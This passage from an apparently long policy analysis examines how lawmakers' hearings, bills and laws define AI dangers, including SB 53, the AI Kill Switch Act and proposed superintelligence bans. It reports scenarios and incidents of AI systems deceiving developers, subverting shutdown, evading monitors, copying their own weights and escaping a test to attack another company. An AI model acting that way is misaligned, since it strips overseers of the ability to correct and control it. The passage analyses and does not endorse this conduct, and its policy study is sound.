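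Between 2023 and 2026, what Hawley talked about changed much more than the remedy he proposed. At the 2023 hearing he wanted Americans to be able to sue AI companies, and in 2026 he told witnesses, "if you break it, you pay for it." In between, he had begun talking about catastrophe. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that when he opened an inquiry into the company in September, he cited recent warnings of existential risk and called its leaders' decisions "reckless", which made the warnings part of his case against the executives.

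Hawley's interest in liability does not show that he misunderstood the problem, because a company that must pay for whatever its agents do, even if nobody there meant any harm, has a reason to keep them under control. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which assumes a human culprit. He asked Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of damage whether or not it was careless. The weakness of this approach is that courts award damages only after the harm is done. That is possible after a break-in like July's, but not after the kind of failure Kokotajlo fears, which people might notice only when it was too late.

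The same hearing also covered ordinary misuse. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker towards the network that runs the plant and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Here the AI did what its user wanted, and the remedy was better security. A senator could leave with a single worry about AI and hacking, although changing passwords does not protect a developer from agents that deceive it.

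### The word "alignment" in the transcripts

Members of Congress rarely used "alignment" in any of these discussions. The table sorts every form of "align", including "misaligned", in the complete June 2025 House transcript and Kokotajlo's spoken statement. For the July 2023 hearing, it covers only the opening statements and first round of questions. Some speakers combined the technical and values senses.

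| Text | Technical sense | Values sense | Both at once | Ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, July 2023 (opening statements and first round) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| House, June 2025 (whole hearing) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo's spoken statement, September 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Members account for only four of the 14 uses, and three of those use the word in its ordinary sense. Blumenthal said the White House's principles "align with" what senators had said. Hawley imagined Claude "aligned and integrated and folded into" Google's search engine. Shontel Brown asked in 2025 how to help workers move into "AI-aligned roles". In the fourth, Krishnamoorthi said a bill he was preparing would require AGI "to be aligned with human values". He had just said that no AI should be released until people knew it was safe, so he probably had control in mind as well as values. But a company could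 not tell from the phrase which values it had to satisfy or how to prove that it had.

Bengio's three uses of the word "alignment" explain some of the confusion. He told senators that it meant ensuring that AI systems "act as intended, in agreement with our values and norms". Researchers see acting as intended and agreeing with our values and norms as two parts of one problem. A senator could reasonably notice only the second part and conclude that alignment is about whose norms a chatbot follows.

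Clark used the word that way in the House. After Krishnamoorthi showed that the Chinese model DeepSeek would write a blog post promoting anorexia, Clark said that its makers tested it for "alignment with CCP doctrine" and did nothing else to make it safe. Clark was objecting to the doctrine. A model that reliably repeated the party's views would also be aligned in the technical sense, if its developers intended that.

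All six uses of the term in Kokotajlo's statement are technical, including one in a quotation from the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam: "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." Selsam is describing systems that hide what they are trying to do. His sentence would make little sense if "aligned" referred to political values, since anyone can check a chatbot's answers against a party's doctrine. No count is available for the senators' remarks at that hearing, or for the Commerce hearing and the House roundtable.

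Counting uses of the word "alignment" does not measure how often members discussed either idea. In May 2023, at the first "Oversight of AI" hearing, Coons said that China was insisting that its AI reinforce the core values of the Communist Party. He wanted to promote AI that "reinforces and strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) reported his worry that Chinese models would promote a pro-China "point of view". Coons was talking about alignment in the values sense without using the word. A month later, Schumer called for AI systems that "align with our democratic values".

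Coons's remark assumes that developers can give an AI system whatever values they choose, but the technical problem of alignment is that they may not be able to. Moran came closer to that problem when he described systems that write their own rules. Neither man used the word "alignment," so a search of the transcripts for "align" would find Brown's question about jobs but not their remarks.

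## What bills and laws treat as the danger

A bill has to be more specific about the danger of AI than a speech in Congress does, because companies cannot comply with a law and courts cannot enforce it unless it defines the harm. Since 2025, legislators in the United States and Britain have written definitions of AI systems that evade their developers, hide what they are doing or pursue goals nobody gave them. One such definition is already law in California. Most AI legislation still deals with other things, and by late September 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills that go furthest on loss of control.

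### People who use AI to do harm

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It covers "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real images. Platforms must remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request. The forger may use AI or other technical means, so the offence depends almost entirely on what a person publishes rather than on how an AI system behaves.

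State laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) work much the same way. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to create a deceptive video of a real person and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. Most states have since passed laws against sexual deepfakes, political ones or both.

Many federal bills would punish other kinds of misuse. Steptoe's tracker lists a ban on AI-made child pornography, a ban on sexual forgeries of identifiable people, and the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. None had moved past introduction by March 2026. Another bill would have the secretary of homeland security assess threats from "the use of generative artificial intelligence for terrorism", according to The Daily Signal's *Legislation to Monitor AI Threats Up for House Vote* (2025).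 In all these bills, the AI does what its user wants, and the government's task is to deter, punish or watch the user.

### Companies that use biased software

The best-known federal bill on institutional harm is the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced it in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, but Congress has not passed any version. The 2019 version would have required large companies to study their automated decision systems for "impacts on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy, and security".

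Colorado did pass a law of this kind, the AI Act of 2024, which required the developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It was the first comprehensive AI law in any state, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026.

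Colorado's new AI law drops the requirement to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. A company could therefore meet its new duties by properly explaining a biased decision, although older laws against discrimination would still apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the starting date, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

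Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the state senate, sponsored both laws. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he was perhaps a little ahead of his time. These remarks don't suggest that he had stopped worrying about discrimination.

### Misuse and loss of control in one definition

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.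 The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause is about misuse, since somebody has to want the weapon. The clause on evading control can apply without anyone intending harm. The clause on unsupervised crimes covers both cases, because it depends on whether a person was supervising the agent and doesn't specify where the agent's goal came from. It would apply if a gang told an AI agent to empty thousands of bank accounts and left it unsupervised. It would also apply if an agent stole the same money, without anyone asking, to pay for its own computing.

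That may be sensible drafting, because victims need protection in either case and investigators may not know at first whether a person gave the order. But it makes SB 53 hard to classify by framing. The legislature's findings mention risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses these two categories, so California's findings share vocabulary with expert reports, though this doesn't show what individual legislators had read.

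The law relies mostly on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The plan must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Someone who thought of AI as ordinary software would have little reason to write that clause, since ordinary software doesn't try to evade its makers' control.

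Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped and damaged only computers might therefore go unreported unless it had also deceived its developer or done damage on a catastrophic scale.

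SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 does not include that requirement. Newsom has since signed two more laws, SB 813, on independent organisations that assess new frontier models, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors. Neither requires a kill switch (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

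#### Versions in New York and Washington

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered "critical harm", meaning harm to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model that does something with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows.

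In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a bill in Congress that also uses California's definition. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) repeats the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and all three clauses, with small changes such as the addition of cyber weapons. It is stricter about incidents, because any loss of control of a frontier model would count, even if no one were injured.

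The bill would require the largest developers to have their precautions assessed by independent organisations with a federal licence. It defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Assessors would have to compare benefits such as medical discoveries or higher productivity with a chance of disaster that nobody can measure well, so an alignment researcher and an economist could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

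### Goals that nobody intended

The day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that covers loss of control in more detail. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

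The bill lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario". In one, an AI system "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators". This is close to the technical definition of misalignment. A separate term, "scheming behavior", covers a system that deceives people by hiding its abilities and objectives or by trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism.

Other items on the list are much broader. Under the bill, control is lost if a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that writes 300 words when someone asked for 200 would meet this definition. The word "programming" also suggests ordinary software. The breadth would do limited harm in a programme that collects data, but would be a serious flaw in a law that imposed a fine for every such incident.

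The bill also covers misuse and institutional harm. Its "adverse AI incidents" include weaponisation by a foreign adversary or terrorist group and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". So Hawley and Blumenthal added loss of control to their list of dangers and kept the ones they had raised at hearings since 2023.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

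Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran use a narrower definition in the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system pursues, outside structured testing, "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". Disobeying an instruction is one of the examples, but only where the stakes are high, as with critical infrastructure, so a chatbot that ignores a request for shorter answers would not give the Department of Homeland Security grounds to act.

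This definition separates misuse from loss of control more clearly than SB 53 does. If a criminal orders an agent to steal, theft is a goal the operator intended, so the agent is not out of control on the most natural reading. The bill also covers interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction and concealing an action or intention from a monitoring system. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime.

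The bill applies to companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it seems to leave out a model that a developer keeps only for its own use. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, which must take place in a controlled environment. If an agent broke out of a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did shortly before the bill was introduced, lawyers could argue about whether the test ended when the agent got out.

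Lieu and Moran define the danger partly as a system that subverts its shutdown mechanism, yet their remedy is to require a shutdown mechanism. Stopping the computers from outside would work against many failures, but it might not work against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. The bill itself counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a loss of control.

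A less drastic bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, deals with one route to such a system: AI that can carry out AI research by itself. MeriTalk reports that Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, want a federal centre to track how well AI systems can do this. Their bill would give the government more information but would not prohibit any AI development.

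#### What counts as AI

These three bills regulate the possibility that AI will not serve the objectives people set for it, but their definitions describe AI as serving those objectives. Hawley and Blumenthal define AI as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act borrow a definition from a 2020 federal law that contains the same phrase.

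SB 53 avoids the problem by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives", which can include a goal that nobody wrote down. The draft British bill on superintelligence goes further and defines an AI system by its ability to adapt "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". This definition comes closest to the picture of AI as "grown" that campaigners have tried to get across to lawmakers. The American phrase "human-defined objectives" preserves an older idea of what AI is, though it is probably just standard legal wording, and no court is likely to exempt a rogue system because humans did not define its objectives.

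### Sherman's "creature"

A bill by Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, focuses on the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than on misuse. In its description of the bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his office acknowledges that both good and bad people can use AI as a powerful tool, but says the bill "does not focus on artificial intelligence as a tool in human hands".

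The bill would authorise research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Researchers would look for ways to monitor AI systems for "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication", or goals of their own, and to prevent them from developing any of these. Sherman argues that the government must pay because companies have no financial interest in such work. He compares the few million dollars he wants with the trillions the country spends on defence against China and Russia.

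Unlike the other bills, this one would directly fund research on the technical problem. SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for tests of finished systems, and the AI Kill Switch Act requires a way to stop them. All three leave it to others to find out how to give an AI system the intended goals. Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, but it asks for much less than the worldwide halt that Soares and Yudkowsky propose in their book.

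Self-awareness fits poorly with the rest of Sherman's list. In the usual technical argument for loss of control, an AI system does not need to be aware of anything. A system that resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing a task is dangerous whether or not it has inner experience. NIST could spend its money testing AI systems for consciousness, find none, and miss a system with a harmful goal. Some of the British lawmakers whom García Martínez briefed also believed that an AI system had to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers.

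Sherman also says that "virtually no research is being done" to stop AI systems from acquiring ambitions. That is an exaggeration, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 1,780 papers on AI safety, even if only some of them concern this problem. His claim that companies do very little is easier to defend if it means very little compared with what they spend on making AI more powerful.

In June 2026 Sherman tried to put similar ideas into a much larger House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would expand a definition to include AI that may show signs of "ambition", among them "misalignment", self-improvement and deception. It also mentions "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy, or shutdown avoidance". An instrumental strategy is one a system adopts because it helps with some other goal, as in Bostrom's argument about shutdown. The amendment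 also lists indicators of self-awareness, including "self referencing consciousness".

A shorter text, also titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would only have expressed the opinion of Congress. It recommends that the government "work with frontier artificial intelligence companies" on such research. On the page about his own bill, Sherman dismisses the companies' research as inadequate and wants the government to take it over. He may have changed his mind about the companies or thought that colleagues would more readily accept a partnership.

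### Bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who break the prohibition would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

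The summary defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or AI with sufficient capabilities to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. Both definitions depend on a system's capabilities and don't mention its goals, so even a superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would be illegal.

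Voters could support the ban because they fear rogue machines or because they fear what a billionaire would do with an obedient superintelligence. The bill's list of warning signs also covers both kinds of danger. Casar told reporters that the bill would forbid systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Help with weapons is a misuse problem, while deception and self-modification are mostly problems of control.

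The British equivalent also depends on capability. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, presented the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and published its text. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. That wording would cover an obedient system that a faction used to seize power as well as a system that acted for itself.

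Sobel's speech was about the second danger only, which is not apparent from the definition alone. He said superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", not just a tool, and could improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control.

Other parts of the draft do reflect it. The draft would criminalize developing superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Developers accused of doing so intentionally could not cite a code of practice for reducing the risks as a defense. When judging recklessness, courts would have to disregard precautions meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one. A company's belief that it had solved alignment would not protect it. The draft would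 also prohibit work on automating AI research, which could lead to systems that build their successors.

ControlAI supports a separate amendment that would give the UK government the power to shut down dangerous AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* page says the amendment's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to "escape human oversight", and that the amendment could be the first law anywhere to define the term.

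### "Alignment" in the legal texts

Almost none of these texts uses the word "alignment" for the technical problem. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses it once, in a passage about "ensuring alignment between identified risks and regulatory responses". SB 53 encourages policymakers to "align incentives" and calls for officials to align certain definitions with federal ones. The AI Kill Switch Act does not contain the word "alignment". The clear exception is Sherman's June 2026 amendment, which lists "misalignment" alongside deception and shutdown avoidance but does not define it.

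The idea of alignment is still present wherever a bill refers to goals that developers did not intend. Drafters have good reasons to describe the behaviour and avoid the term. A court could examine logs to see whether a system disabled its monitor. It would have a harder time deciding whether the system was aligned, particularly if one side's expert used the word in its technical sense and the other side's expert used it in the values sense.

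The values sense has had more success in an executive order. In July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma the models must not favour. The danger it addresses is that developers have built the wrong politics into a product.

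A developer that wanted to comply with the president's order would still face a version of the technical problem, because it would have to make a model behave neutrally in millions of conversations nobody had checked. The order treats bias chiefly as a choice companies make, while Sherman treats a harmful goal as something that may appear without any company choosing it. Someone searching for laws on "AI values" or "aligned AI" could easily find the order and miss the AI Kill Switch Act.

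### How many texts concern each harm

Loss of control is a small part of what federal AI documents discuss. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 bills, laws, executive orders and other federal documents whose latest major activity was between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They used the categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository, which Allaham and colleagues had applied to the news. They counted a document as detailed on a risk if it set out specific measures against that risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

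| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| AI that is not capable or reliable enough | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19.0% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
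| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |

Fraud came up about four times as often as AI with its own goals, and discrimination more than twice as often. The 5.6 percent for AI with its own goals is not directly comparable to the 6.7 percent of North American news articles on AI harms that mentioned existential risk, because the news figure excludes articles that reported no harm and existential risk is a different category. Still, the two figures are close, and in both counts the subject was present but marginal.

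The table also suggests that lawmakers don't think only of people behaving badly, since the two most common risks in it are technical. When outsiders can hack a system or it fails in bad weather, the danger comes from a weakness in the system rather than from a malicious user or an AI with its own goals. Many officials seem to have thought of AI as they think of other equipment, as something that has to be secure and work properly.

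Hung and colleagues count proposals and enacted laws together, so their figures can't show what share of enacted law concerns each harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the underlying data, has a dashboard with a filter for enacted documents. The initiative warns that the language model that classified the texts tends to find risks that are not there. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers compared the model with human reviewers on only six documents before using it on the whole collection. The true number of documents about AI with its own goals may therefore be lower than 38.

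The count also gives every document equal weight, so part of a flood-forecasting law that names AI as a possible research topic counts as much as an executive order covering the whole government. The data end before the July 2026 incident and that summer's bills, so a new count would probably find more on loss of control.

This table includes only selected prominent laws and bills, so readers cannot use it to calculate the missing percentages. It does show that the record looks different when enacted laws are separated from proposals.

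| Bill or law | Harm in its definitions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Misuse | Law since May 2025 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (US) | Institutional harm | Reintroduced in 2025, not passed |
| Colorado AI Act | Institutional harm | Passed in 2024, replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
| SB 53 (California) | Misuse and loss of control | Law since September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Misuse and autonomous crimes | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
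| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Loss of control, misuse, harm to rights and jobs | Introduced in September 2025, sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act (US) | Loss of control | Proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Loss of control | Introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Misuse and loss of control | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Dangerous capabilities, whoever directs them | Unveiled in September 2026 |
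| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Dangerous capabilities, whoever directs them | Presented in September 2026 without government support |

The California and New York laws that deal with loss of control also deal with misuse, and they rely mainly on disclosure. The measures that would force a shutdown or forbid superintelligence are all proposals. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that lawmakers in Washington had "so far not reached consensus on a federal framework for AI". In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, but LaCasse thought the chance of Congress passing one before the November elections might be remote.

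### Why a bill's topic is weak evidence of belief

Several sponsors of bills against AI misuse have also shown concern about loss of control, so those bills are an incomplete record of what their sponsors fear. Ted Lieu is behind both the AI Fraud Deterrence Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. His partner on the fraud bill, the Florida Republican Neal Dunn, told a hearing in 2025 that he was disturbed by the idea of his computer turning on him. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers deepfakes, before they began work on their safety bill.

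Committee jurisdiction also affects what a bill says, because a sponsor who wants a particular committee or agency to handle it has to describe the danger in terms that suit that body. Lieu and Moran wrote their bill as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act, which makes a rogue AI system a matter for the Department of Homeland Security. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy. LaCasse reports that House Democrats who want a special committee on AI may struggle to win over colleagues whose own committees already oversee the subject.

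Party interest also affects which dangers legislators address. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win. A Republican who privately feared superintelligence would take less political risk with a bill about Chinese chips or online predators than with one about superintelligence. Sanders has the opposite incentive. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes his proposed ban as a sign that he sees an audience for much more aggressive policy, even if the bill does not advance.

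In March 2026 he introduced his other AI bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Developers train powerful models in data centres, so the moratorium could slow the development of superintelligence, even though the title does not mention it and a bill tracker might file the bill under energy or construction.

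Sponsors must also think about what can pass. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, included a shutdown requirement in that bill but not in SB 53 a year later. The governor's veto of SB 1047 explains that change better than a new view of the danger would. In Britain, though, members of parliament often propose bills without government support to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The government refused to back Sobel's bill on the day he presented it, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel could therefore propose life sentences without having to persuade a majority.

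Finally, the bills share wording. Obernolte's bill follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. The Lieu-Moran and Hawley-Blumenthal bills both use the term "loss-of-control scenario" and refer to a system that alters its "operational rules" without authorisation. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that has certain abilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them, a phrase already in Hawley's bill. These repetitions may come from the earlier bills or from advisers who worked on several texts. A sponsor can adopt a precise definition of a system with unintended goals without being able to explain how it would acquire them.

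## Cases where a book or programme reached a lawmaker

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, wants federal scientists to study how to keep AI from acquiring its own goals. He has recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and taken advice on a bill from one of its authors. This connects a popular book to legislation far more directly than sales figures or polls could. But Sherman was already talking about self-aware, ambitious computers in 2003, 22 years before the book came out. The other cases have different weaknesses as evidence, and an event, a campaign group or the AI industry explains most of the recent bills on loss of control better than a book does.

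### Sherman and the bestseller

Rep. Brad Sherman held up the book at the hearing and said that AI companies weren't really focused on the issue it raised and that its title told people all they needed to know. His gesture inspired *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey of what members of Congress have said about AI, published on January 16, 2026. His office's page about the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act says that the book's title summarises the risk and that the office consulted Nate Soares, among others.

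Both references are to the title, which a person can quote without reading the book. The bill's page doesn't mention the book's argument that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose. The consultation with Soares is better evidence that the book's ideas reached Sherman, since an author can explain them in person.

It is more doubtful that the book changed Sherman's mind, because his earlier views are on record. In May 2003 the House Science Committee was working on a bill to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, wanted 5 percent of the research money to go to studying its social and ethical effects, but the committee voted them down. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) quotes Sherman as saying that nobody knew whether computer engineers could create "a computer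 that's self-aware and ambitious". He suggested that one of humanity's last big decisions might be whether to be replaced by a genetically engineered organism or by a computer.

Sherman developed these ideas in *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), a speech to a healthcare technology conference. He expected people to use intelligent computers to create still more intelligent ones, in "a positive feedback loop". To those who thought a malevolent computer would be harmless as long as it stayed in a box, he replied that somebody would sell it hands in return for a good stock tip. Both points are now common in arguments about superintelligence.

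Sherman's speech is an imperfect record of what he thought in 2007. The version on his website carries two different dates from that year, and he updated it in October 2013. One footnote cites an article from spring 2008, so he must have added at least that later. But even the 2013 update came before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sherman (2019), in *Engineered Intelligence*, gave the House Science Committee almost the same text on May 17, 2019.

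| Idea | Before the book | After the book |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that are self-aware and ambitious | 2003 remarks, speech, 2019 statement | Bill's page |
| What happened to the Neanderthals when a more intelligent species arrived | Speech, 2019 statement | Bill's page |
| Government work on computers without ambition | Speech and 2019 statement, which urge the defence research agency DARPA to do it | Bill, which gives the work to NIST |
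| AI models that deceive, cheat and plot murder | Absent | Bill's page, which cites *Nature* |
| Self-preservation as an "instrumental strategy" | Absent | Sherman's June 2026 amendment |

The last row is the best evidence that Sherman learned something new. In the speech, he defined ambition as a survival instinct plus a desire to affect the world in order to survive. He said his washing machine didn't seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. He took some comfort from this, because a very intelligent computer might be like the washing machine. The amendment's phrase "instrumental strategy" belongs to Bostrom's argument about shutdown, which applies even to a machine with no survival instinct and so removes that comfort.

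Soares is an obvious possible source for the term, but AI safety researchers use it widely, and another adviser or an aide could have supplied it. Sherman also hasn't given up his older view, since the same amendment lists signs of self-awareness.

Sherman also did not adopt the book's remedy, a worldwide halt. His office points out that the six-month pause in AI research that Elon Musk and others asked for in 2023 never happened, and that no future pause is likely. He wants a research programme instead, much like the one he had been urging on DARPA. The book gave him a slogan, an ally and possibly a better account of why a machine would resist shutdown, but it was not the source of his worry or his policy.

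An older popular book may have contributed more to Sherman's worry. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in 2002, swarms of tiny robots hunt living creatures and reproduce. The Hill reported that warnings "by writers such as Crichton and by scientists" had spurred Sherman to ask his questions about the future of the species. This is a reporter's summary that groups novelists with scientists, and it does not establish that Sherman had read *Prey*. But it dates from when he was forming his view, while the evidence about the 2025 bestseller comes from two decades later. The novel is also about machines that nobody could control, the danger that popular accounts supposedly leave out.

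### Murphy's chemistry post

In late March 2023 Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry without anyone programming it to, and that people were not ready for what was coming. AI researchers objected that a language model picks up chemistry because its training text contains chemistry, not because it decides to study the subject.

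Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology, had made a very similar claim on March 9 in a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". The claim is unusual enough to suggest that Murphy's post drew on the talk. But the post named no source, and OpenAI's own account of GPT-4, published in mid-March, is another possible one because it covered tests of the model's chemistry abilities. Without a statement from Murphy or an aide that he had seen the talk, its influence on him is a reasonable guess.

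If the talk did reach Murphy, he took from it a garbled version of a real technical point. Developers do discover abilities in their models that they had not planned, which is one reason the models are hard to predict. Murphy turned this into a claim that a machine had chosen to learn. The issue doesn't seem to have become his main concern. *What Washington Says About AGI* describes him as only somewhat worried about AI safety, and more focused on lost jobs and AI's spiritual effects on people.

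### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance publicly told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, and the paper was *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about losing control of AI, published the month before. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and deceive their developers, and in one of its two endings they kill almost everyone.

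Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might continue and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. A few months earlier, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. He announced no change of view and proposed nothing that Kokotajlo had asked for, so he passes only the first test.

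Vance could have understood *AI 2027* and still given this answer, since fear of China is one of the main reasons the fictional company keeps going after its researchers find signs of misalignment. Readers could conclude either that both countries need an agreement or that America has to win. Vance presides over the Senate but is not a member of Congress, so his case shows what a politician can do with such a text without giving direct evidence about bills.

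### The clip from *The Matrix*

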